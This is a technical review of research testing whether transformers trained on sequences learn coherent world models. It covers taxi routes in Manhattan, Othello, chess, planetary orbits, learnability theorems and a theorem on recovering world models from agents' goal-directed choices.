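They conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, because compression improves only as distinction gets worse. This is true at the extremes, but at 0.01% the model scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, which is much closer to the real map than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest paths, which do poorly at every threshold and also when the rule is to accept a model's few most probable moves instead. Balogh and Jelasity's chess tests need no threshold,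 because they look for valid games after which a model makes an illegal move.

### The map drawn from the model's routes

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes imply. They had each model generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. An algorithm then placed the routes on the real intersections, using real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a false street of at most half a mile, chosen to fit as much of the remaining route as possible.

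The map from the random-walk model looks little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest run east, and many would need bridges to pass over others. To test whether a few scattered errors could produce such a map, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and mislabelled a random turn in 20% of them, matching the share of the model's own routes that were invalid. The map from these corrupted routes was far closer to the real one.

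The control rules out isolated slips as the explanation, but not errors in tracking the taxi's position. After a mislabelled turn, the rest of a control route still follows real streets from the right place. If a model had the right map but tracked the taxi's position incorrectly, its next turns would fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add long false streets to connect the two places. A map drawn from routes alone therefore cannot distinguish a wrong map from a wrong position on a correct one.

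### Detours

A driver who meets a closed road needs directions from wherever the detour leads. To simulate detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with a random legal one with a fixed probability at each step, always leaving a valid route to the destination. The table gives the share of valid rides.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
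| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 40 tokens. If the test routes were similar, a 1% chance of replacing each turn would affect about a third of rides. The share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points, so one replaced turn was usually enough to make a ride invalid. The random-walk model's share of valid rides stayed high until half of the turns were replaced, but it fell to 51% when Vafa and colleagues replaced 75% of the turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

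These results do not depend on a probability threshold, and the model that does best here also has the best compression and distinction scores. They are also the strongest evidence that the shortest-path models' problem matters in practice, because a navigation tool that fails after one missed exit is not much use, even if it finds the best route 97% of the time when nothing goes wrong.

### The two Othello networks

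Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two copies of Othello-GPT. The copy trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The copy trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Replacing 10% of moves with random legal ones left 5% of the championship copy's games valid, while at least 96% of the synthetic copy's games stayed valid in every detour test.

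So a transformer trained only on next moves can come close to passing these tests, and the bad results in Manhattan are not inevitable. As with the streets, the Othello transformer trained on random legal moves did far better than the one trained on purposeful play. But it also had more games to train on, so it is harder to tell whether variety or quantity made the difference than it is with the noisy shortest paths. Either way, the pattern is a problem for applications, because the records people have of taxi rides, expert games or medical treatments mostly show purposeful behavior.

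### Language models and seating puzzles

The 2024 paper also tests eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The models date from that year or earlier, so the results are now dated. A state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it contradicts none of the earlier ones. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues gave a model two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible, then asked whether a further statement was possible after each set. They tried five further statements for each pair of sets.

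GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. Llama-3 (70B) solved 98% and scored 0.25. Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40%, although their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). The highest distinction recall was 0.57.

The scoring again makes small error rates look large. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its two judgements of the same statement then agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs agree only 37% of the time. GPT-4's score of 0.21 would correspond to a mistake in about one judgement out of six. That is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but it could come from slips in reasoning as easily as from an incoherent representation of the seating.

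### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the random-walk model's activations and reached a very different conclusion from Vafa and colleagues. They found a direction for each intersection, and with these directions they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move led to the destination in at least one test.

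Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned the streets. They added the direction for one intersection to the activations, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. Othello-GPT lacks this kind of evidence, which tests the rule for getting from one state to the next and not just the state. The model also seems to update its position from recent positions instead of recomputing it from all the moves each time. Beckmann and colleagues call the map highly faithful, which describes the intersections better than the streets, since the correct intersection did not rank first for almost a quarter of the streets.

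The model makes illegal turns because its directions for 4,516 intersections overlap heavily, with 90% of their variance in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's direction stronger, and the model then outputs a turn that is legal there. That turn is often legal at the current intersection too, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. Illegal turns are most likely late in a ride when the taxi is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. In the test with random pairs, destinations were a median of 32 moves away at the start, compared with 9 in training. The model made an illegal move in 8.5% of those rides, although a probe could still read the taxi's position with 99% accuracy. Strengthening the position signal or removing the noise made illegal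 moves much less likely.

Their account of the compression test challenges the 2024 paper most directly. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the activations after both histories gave the same, correct intersection. They then kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the activations after the two histories still gave the same intersection in 99.8% of cases. For this model, the compression score seems to depend largely on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

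This is good evidence that incoherent routes do not imply an incoherent map. However, the detailed analysis concerns the random-walk model, which was the most robust of the three, and it doesn't explain why a shortest-path model fails after one replaced turn. An accurate map in the activations also doesn't make the generated routes correct. Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by what a model generates, and by that definition the random-walk model still fails.

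### Testing what a model learns next

The Myhill-Nerode tests require a finite automaton, which rules out most of physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed the inductive-bias probe, which does not have this restriction. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to particular tasks. Its inductive bias is how it generalises when a few examples leave many answers open. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should be able to use a few force measurements to predict the forces everywhere else, because the masses, positions and velocities that determine the orbit also determine the force.

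The method is simplest for a finite set of states. The tester gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled histories. The tester then records the model's predictions for other histories, and repeats the process with new labels 100 times. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after history $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Two scores summarise the results:

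$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big]$$

R-IB is high if histories that end in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if histories that end in different states get different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

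One of their worlds is almost the same as the corridor from the beginning, with up to five squares and an extra move for standing still. With five squares, every network they trained always ranked a legal move first. But the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that Ha and Schmidhuber used for M, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A recurrent network must carry information forward in a fixed-size state, which may be why it groups histories better.

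In the corridor and in Othello, the networks more often confused states that had the same legal moves. This fits the overlap that Beckmann and colleagues found between intersections with the same legal turns. Next-token training rewards a network for distinguishing states only to the extent that their future moves differ.

The Othello results also include evidence that predicting moves taught the transformer something about the board that it could use for a new task, even though its scores on the probe were weak. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict which colour had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

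### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on unseen solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and it could continue an orbit for a long time.

They then ran the probe with labels that were linear functions of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

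A second experiment used the force itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Newton's law is

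$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In five samples of solar systems the search returned five different formulas, and none was Newton's. Two of them were

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

The formula on the left does not include the distance $r$. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the task was feasible.

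The results show that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, and that whatever they do follow differs from sample to sample. They don't show that the transformer contains five different theories of gravity. The search builds formulas from sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and it returns its best attempt even when no simple law fits.

In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the 10 values as forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the remaining times were poor. Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in their training data, so the difficulty was in using it without a cue.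 The result is largely anecdotal, because it comes from only five solar systems and one style of prompt. The experiment also tests a different skill from the 2024 seating puzzles.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how its coordinates were tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for any other two. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained model, the best linear readout of position from the token vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely will struggle to compute the distances that the inverse-square law depends on.

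They trained transformers on plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions to keep small errors from building up. A network that received the last 100 positions predicted orbits well, but its activations mainly encoded the geometry of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes ($R^2 \approx 0.998$), which is how Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The activations clearly encoded force ($R^2 \approx 0.999$) only when the network received just two positions.

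There is a simple reason for that. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's second law gives approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{\mathbf{F}_t}{m}$$

Both positions on the right-hand side are in the input, so the network only has to work out the force. A network that predicts accurately from two positions almost has to compute it. The strength of the sun's gravity was the same for every orbit in these simulations, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes but did not run the inductive-bias probe, so their results do not show whether their network would generalise to new tasks as Newton's laws require.

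The result is still useful because it shows that the format of the data can determine which description of the world a network learns. It also shows that a network with a deeper description does not necessarily predict better, since the networks that received long histories and fitted ellipses had lower errors than the one that computed forces.

### Training for more consistent states

Other researchers have tried to make sequence models more coherent by changing the training objective, for example by having the network predict several tokens ahead. This encourages it to treat histories with the same future alike. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found a side effect when they trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened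 the step from A to D, which was not in the data, because D, like C, leads to E.

Their remedy trains the network to predict the activation it will have after reading further moves. On the Manhattan shortest paths, this raised compression precision from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid rides with 1% detours from 0.692 to 0.733, but lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.285. With 1,000 trials per score, each gain is only a little over two standard errors. The improved model still failed six in every seven compression tests, so predicting further ahead improved coherence much less than training on random walks did.

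Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a second, small network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next activation $h_{t+1}$ from its final activation $h_t$ and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the usual next-token prediction are both perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. They report significant gains over ordinary training in the compactness of the representations and in accuracy on later tasks.

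The theorem does not guarantee that R and RRL get the same vector, since a vector that stored the entire history would also be a belief state. Any pressure to merge the two must come from training, where simpler activations are easier for the small network to predict.

If tokens are actions, the small network maps a state and an action to a next state, which makes it an explicit dynamics model attached to a sequence model. A tester could query it directly and compare its transitions with the street map. But the transformer can generate routes without the small network, so correct transitions there would not prove that the transformer's turns are legal.

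## Searching for chess games that make a model break the rules

One way to test a sequence model's output directly is to look for a valid history after which the model makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity did this for chess by training 24 models on lists of moves, then writing programs that play legal chess against the models and choose each move to provoke an illegal reply.

### What soundness requires

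Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a history $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move the model outputs. In most of the experiments the model uses greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs whatever it rates most probable. The model is sound if, for every valid history $s$ after which the game is not yet over,

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

A single illegal reply to any valid history makes the model unsound. Declaring the game over too early also counts as a failure.

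Soundness is weaker than the property that Vafa and colleagues tested, because their definition also requires a model to allow every legal move. In the three-square corridor, a model that outputs R on square 1 and L on squares 2 and 3 is sound but not complete, because it never outputs R on square 2. Unlike the Myhill-Nerode scores, soundness needs neither a probability threshold nor a finite automaton. But it depends only on the move the model chooses, so a model could give an illegal move a probability of 49% after every history and still be sound.

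Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, also evaluate chess models without looking at their activations. They analyse the distributions of legal moves that follow from a position, so their method works on models whose internals are hidden.

### Why soundness without completeness

Balogh and Jelasity settle for soundness because of a theorem that Mark Gold proved in 1967. In Gold's setting, a teacher picks a set of strings (a "language") from a known list of candidates and shows a learner only its members, one at a time, so that every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which language the teacher picked. Gold proved that no learner is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer, even if the candidates are only the languages that finite automata produce.

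*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a short proof of the same kind, with integers in place of strings. The candidates are all sequences of evenly spaced integers, some with a lowest member and some endless in both directions. The teacher starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting. At some point the learner has to guess "all integers from 0 up", because that may be the right answer. The teacher then shows −1 and continues counting upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on forever. Every integer is eventually shown, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

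A model that was both sound and complete would accept exactly the right set, so it would have identified that set. Producing new members is much easier. A learner that has seen 3 and 7 can safely answer 11, 15 and 19, because every candidate set that contains 3 and 7 also contains those numbers. It can do this without ever learning whether 5 belongs.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this works for any countable list of infinite languages, provided the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. Their learner goes through the list in order and discards candidates that the examples contradict. Among the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies inside all the surviving candidates before it, so the kept candidates are nested. The true language eventually becomes one of them and stays there, and every later one lies inside it. From then on, any string the learner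 picks from the innermost candidate it has reached belongs to the true language.

The innermost language may be a very small part of the true language, though. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the definition of successful generation lets a learner leave out some valid strings. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner must give up this breadth to guarantee validity.

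To be sound in chess, a model must validly continue whatever history its opponent creates, not just produce some valid game. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cover this case too, assuming that every candidate language has arbitrarily long continuations of the given prompt. But they show that no fixed number of examples is enough, even with two candidates. Suppose both candidates contain every string that begins with *a*. One also contains the odd-length strings that begin with *b*, and the other contains the even-length ones. A teacher can show any number of strings beginning with *a* and then ask for a continuation of *b*, and the learner can only guess whether the string's length should be odd or even.

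These theorems apply only loosely to chess. The training games have at most 150 moves, so the number of possible games is finite. A learner that always guessed that the possible games are exactly those it had seen would be right once it had seen them all, but there are too many for any computer to process. The theorem about generation also concerns a specially designed learner, so it gives no reason to expect gradient descent on a transformer to find a sound model. It only means that finding one isn't ruled out in principle.

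### An opponent that plays only legal moves

The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. At each turn the adversary considers all its legal moves and picks the one with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} f(M, s\,a)$$

Here $s\,a$ is the history with White's move $a$ added. The model then replies, and the adversary wins if the reply is illegal. Because White never breaks the rules, each win produces a legal history that the model continued with an illegal move.

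Balogh and Jelasity tried three scoring functions. The illegal-move oracle looks one move ahead and scores a move by the probability of the model's most probable illegal reply:

$$f_{\text{IMO}}(M, s\,a) = \max_{b \,\notin\, W(s\,a)} M(b \mid s\,a)$$

If three candidate moves would give the model's most likely illegal reply probabilities of 2%, 30% and 10%, the oracle plays the move that leads to 30%. If the model still replies legally, the oracle searches again from the new position.

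The board-state oracle picks the move after which a linear probe for the board makes the largest error. Adversarial detours, taken from Vafa and colleagues, pick the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. One baseline plays random legal moves. The other plays the legal move for White to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it tends to help the model rather than challenge it.

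### Twenty-four models

The models use six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the cap of 150 moves allows 75 for each side.

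The simplest objective is next-token prediction. The second trains the model to give equal probability to every legal option at each step, instead of predicting the one a player chose. This shows the model which moves are illegal as well as which are legal, so it provides more information than Gold's teacher does. The last two objectives add a board probe to each of these, trained jointly with the network to encourage the network to track the board.

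All the models have GPT-2's architecture, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games against each model, using a different ten-move opening from that model's training data for each game. Greedy decoding makes the model's replies deterministic, so without different openings, an adversary that follows a fixed rule would play the same game every time.

### 99.86% legal moves and a 97.2% failure rate

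On test games, the models trained on the large datasets (10 million random games, Stockfish and Lichess) make legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the figure is 99.86%. The table shows how this model did against the five adversaries.

| White's rule | Games in which the model failed | Average moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|
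| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 51.5 |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 106.5 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | 43.9 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6% | 96.7 |
| The model's own choice | 17.2% | 46.7 |

Small error rates add up over a game. If a model made 75 moves, each with an independent 99.75% chance of being legal, it would make at least one illegal move in about 17% of games. At this model's own rate of 99.86%, it would do so in about 10%. Games against the illegal-move oracle were shorter, with about 26 replies by the model. Independent errors would produce an illegal move in only about 4% of those games, so most of the 97.2% must have another cause.

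One possible explanation is the length of the games. Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their models suddenly become very unreliable after move 150, where the training games stop. This isn't surprising for GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence and never trains the vectors for positions that don't occur in training. But the average of 51.5 moves means that at most 37% of the games can have lasted another 140 moves or more. Only 2.8% of games ended without a failure, so the model failed within the training length in at least about 60% of games.

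The types of failure suggest that the true share is higher. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 44.5 of the 97.2 percentage points to illegal moves and 50.2 to predicting the end of the game when it wasn't over, which leaves 2.5 unassigned. Against random moves, where games lasted about twice as long, 41.6 of the 67.3 points are unassigned. Balogh and Jelasity don't explain the unassigned failures, but their share grows with game length, so they may be largely malformed output after move 150. If so, length explains most of the failures against random moves but few of those against the oracle. Length could also cause some of the wrong endings, because a model trained on no games longer than 150 moves may predict an ending at that point.

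The wrong endings also complicate the comparison with the 99.86% rate of legal moves, because recognising the end of a game is a separate skill. This model predicted the end at the right moment, and nowhere before, in only 68% of test games that finished in checkmate or stalemate. The 44.5% of games with an illegal move is a fairer comparison, and it is still more than four times the share expected over 75 moves if errors were independent.

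Some illegal moves, such as trying to move a piece from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece, clearly suggest that the model has an incorrect representation of the board. But across all the models, most illegal moves involved either choosing a piece that couldn't move, for example because the king was in check and the piece couldn't help, or other errors such as jumping over a piece or castling when it wasn't allowed. The illegal-move oracle provoked these errors more often than the other adversaries did. They may come from applying faulty rules to a correct board, although an incorrect board can produce them too.

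The failures don't depend on greedy decoding. When the model sampled each token from its four most probable ones, the illegal-move oracle still won 95.8% of games. The success rate of adversarial detours rose from 51.6% to 94.4%, which suggests that in unusual positions the model often ranks illegal moves just below its first choice. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, and the illegal-move oracle beat this model's LLaMA counterpart in 97.9% of games.

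### The Lichess model and unfamiliar openings

The next-token model trained on Lichess games looked much better. The illegal-move oracle beat it in just under 39% of games, and random moves beat it in 10.7%.

Part of this resilience may come from playing well. The model rarely broke the rules, yet its games against random moves lasted only 50 moves after the opening on average, so most of them must have ended properly, presumably because it checkmated its opponent. A model that wins quickly has fewer chances to make an illegal move. The Lichess model that learned to give all legal moves equal probability failed in 91.4% of games against random moves, but those games lasted 132 moves after the opening, which took them close to the training limit. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this objective makes a model better at the rules, despite the failure rates, because models trained with it usually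 last longer.

Their explanation for the next-token model's apparent soundness is that it has learned good moves, and good moves are legal. It concentrates its probability on a few sensible replies and stays close to positions like those in its training data. To test this, they replaced the ten-move openings with sequences of random legal moves that were not in the training data. The illegal-move oracle then won far more often:

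| Opening | Illegal-move oracle | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | just under 0.39 | 0.107 |
| 20 random moves | 0.667 | 0.244 |
| 40 random moves | 0.785 | 0.360 |
| 60 random moves | 0.864 | 0.495 |

A database of sensible games contains little evidence about which moves are legal in a position that no sensible player would reach. The taxi models that learned from shortest paths had a similar problem and got lost after one detour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example with *a* and *b* is roughly the same situation, since examples of one kind give the learner no guidance about the other.

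But the openings differ in length as well as familiarity. A game that starts after 60 moves is closer to the training limit, and its positions differ in other ways from those after ten moves. Openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves from real games would separate the effects of length and familiarity, but Balogh and Jelasity compare only with ten-move ones. The increase at 20 moves is the most convincing, since ten extra moves are unlikely to take many games past move 150.

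Training on human games also makes it less clear what counts as an error. In 70% of the Lichess games, the players stopped before the rules required it, usually by resigning. When White played the moves that the Lichess model preferred, the model failed in 28.7% of games. In 21.2% of all games, the failure was ending the game early. The definition of soundness counts this as a rule violation, but the model may be predicting that a human would have resigned.

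### Does the model use the board that a probe reads?

Balogh and Jelasity give four pieces of evidence for their claim that, in most of their models, the decoded board has no causal role in the next prediction.

The board-state oracle increased the probe's errors, but against the model in the first table it won less often than random moves did. This is evidence against the board that the probe reads having a causal role in the model's choice of moves, because if it had one, confusing the probe should have been a good way to provoke illegal moves. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because random moves may owe most of their success to long games. If we count only the failures that the breakdown assigns to illegal moves or wrong endings, the board-state oracle won 51.6% of games and random moves won 25.7%. The oracle also beats random moves on this count for the next-token models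 trained on 500,000 and 2 million random games.

Joint training gives better evidence. When the network and the probe were trained together on 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces rose from 88% to nearly 100%, but the illegal-move oracle's success rate hardly changed (97.6%, compared with 97.2%). The network's last layer held a nearly perfect record of the board, but this didn't help keep the moves legal.

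The illegal moves support the same conclusion. If a model followed a mistaken board, its illegal moves should be legal on that board. Balogh and Jelasity checked this for the moves that the board-state oracle provoked. Their table's caption and their text define the resulting percentage differently, and only the caption's definition fits their conclusion. By that definition, 14.4% of the illegal moves by the model trained on 10 million random games were legal on the board that the probe read, and 5.1% with joint training. In most cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move that the model made.

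The fourth piece of evidence compares gradients. Let $x$ be the activation in the last layer, which both the probe and the network's output step receive. The gradients

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_{NT} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{NT}$$

give the directions in which a small change to $x$ would most increase the probe's error and the move prediction's error. If both relied on the same information in the same form, these directions should overlap. Over 10,000 games per model, the average cosine distance between them was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means a right angle. Changing $x$ slightly to correct the probe's board would therefore have almost no effect on the predicted move.

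The conclusion is limited because these results concern only the last layer. After that layer, the network only converts $x$ into probabilities for the next token. If it uses a board to work out which moves are legal, it must do so in earlier layers, and by the last layer the board may still be present but no longer used. The gradients would then be at right angles even if the board had been essential halfway through the network. The average could also hide gradients that align in some positions and oppose each other in others.

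The Othello experiments edited activations in earlier layers as well, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Balogh and Jelasity made no such edits, and they used a different game, datasets and probes, so their results don't contradict the Othello ones. Their results do show that a probe can read an almost perfect board from a network that is about to make an illegal move, which is a serious problem for anyone who would use a last-layer probe to certify a model. They leave open whether a chess model computes its moves from a board in its middle layers. Someone could test this by editing the activations there to move a piece on the represented board and checking whether the set of likely moves changes accordingly.

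### When the search finds nothing

One legal game followed by an illegal reply proves that a model is unsound, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can check the proof. It doesn't depend on how the adversary found the game or on any theory of what happens inside the network. But it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, since a model that fails in only one of a billion games is still unsound.

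A search that finds no such game does not prove that the model is sound, because another search might succeed. Success rates depend on the search as well as on the model. Against the same Lichess network, the illegal-move oracle won a little under 39% of games from familiar openings. The rate rose to 48.1% when Balogh and Jelasity changed the score from the probability of the most likely illegal reply to the total probability of all illegal replies. With the original score and 20 random opening moves, it was 66.7%.

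All these searches were also narrow. The adversary looked one move ahead, always played White, and started from 1,000 openings, while the rules of chess allow about 69 trillion sequences of ten moves. If a chess model made only legal moves in every game, a tester still could not check it by working through a short list of cases like the four entries in the corridor's table.

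## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Balogh and Jelasity used a chess model's moves to expose its errors. An agent's choices can also reveal how its environment works, provided that the agent is good at reaching goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem which implies that any sufficiently capable agent has learned a predictive model of its environment. The contrast between explicit and implicit models therefore seems less fundamental. A tester can write out the agent's predictive model as a table by asking the agent to choose between goals.

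The theorem counters an argument by Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that agents can behave intelligently by reacting to it, without representing it. Many capable agents since then have been "model-free", which means they learn a policy without a separate dynamics model. A 1970 theorem was presented as proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only, under strong assumptions, that a good regulator acts deterministically. A policy that takes the same action in every state would meet that condition, so the 1970 theorem did not settle whether capable agents need a world model.

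### Goals instead of rewards

In this setting, the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal instead of rewards. A simple goal is to be in a particular state, such as on square 3, and it specifies whether this must happen now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include several sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

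The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. Its competence has two parameters, a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$,

$$\Pr(\text{the agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\pi \text{ succeeds})$$

If $\delta = 0.2$ and the best possible policy reaches some goal half the time, the agent must reach it at least 40% of the time.

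Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem states that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. The proof is a procedure for computing it.

### Two bets on a slippery floor

Suppose a robot starts on square 1 of the three-square corridor, and the floor is slippery. On square 2, the command R takes the robot to square 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The tester doesn't know this probability.

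The tester gives the robot a goal involving ten trials, in each of which it goes to square 2 and moves R. If the robot's first move is R, it succeeds if at most $k$ of the ten trials end on square 3. If its first move is L, it succeeds if more than $k$ do. The first move is therefore a bet on how many trials will end on square 3. There is no deadline and the robot can always return to square 2, so its chance of success with either bet depends only on the floor. The tester asks for the first move at each value of $k$, and the robot never has to carry out the trials.

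| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | L |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | L |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | R |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | R |

A perfect robot switches from L to R at $k = 7$, so the tester estimates the probability as 7/10. The goal has depth 21 because each of the ten trials has two subgoals and the first move adds one more. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145. The tester repeats the procedure for every state, action and outcome to fill in the whole transition table.

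A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. With $\delta = 0.5$, either bet is acceptable at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, because the worse bet still has more than half the better one's chance of winning. The switch can then come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Even an agent with a high failure rate gives an accurate estimate if its goals are deep enough. With $\delta = 0.9$ and a true probability near one half, getting the error below 0.05 takes about 1,000 trials, which means a goal depth of 2,001. Probably no existing agent has a guarantee of any kind at that depth.

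Rare events are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the table for safety. Suppose a move sends the robot down the stairs one time in a thousand. The chance of no fall in 100 trials is about 90%, so even a perfect robot bets that it won't fall, and the tester records a probability of zero. The tester needs at least 693 trials to distinguish this risk from an impossible event. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not have learned low-probability transitions.

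### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent optimal only for goals at the next step need not have learned any transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is best for each goal. If the robot moves R when asked to be on square 3 at the next step, the tester learns that R is at least as good as L, but not whether R works 70% of the time or 20%. Every action might even have the same effect, in which case any choice is optimal.

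The agent must also handle the right goals, not just deep ones. The taxi models found shortest routes but implied an impossible street map. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models had learned only one kind of goal and often failed at it after a detour.

### Experiments with agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of their settings.

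| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average, which is encouraging because real agents are also likely to fail at some goals.

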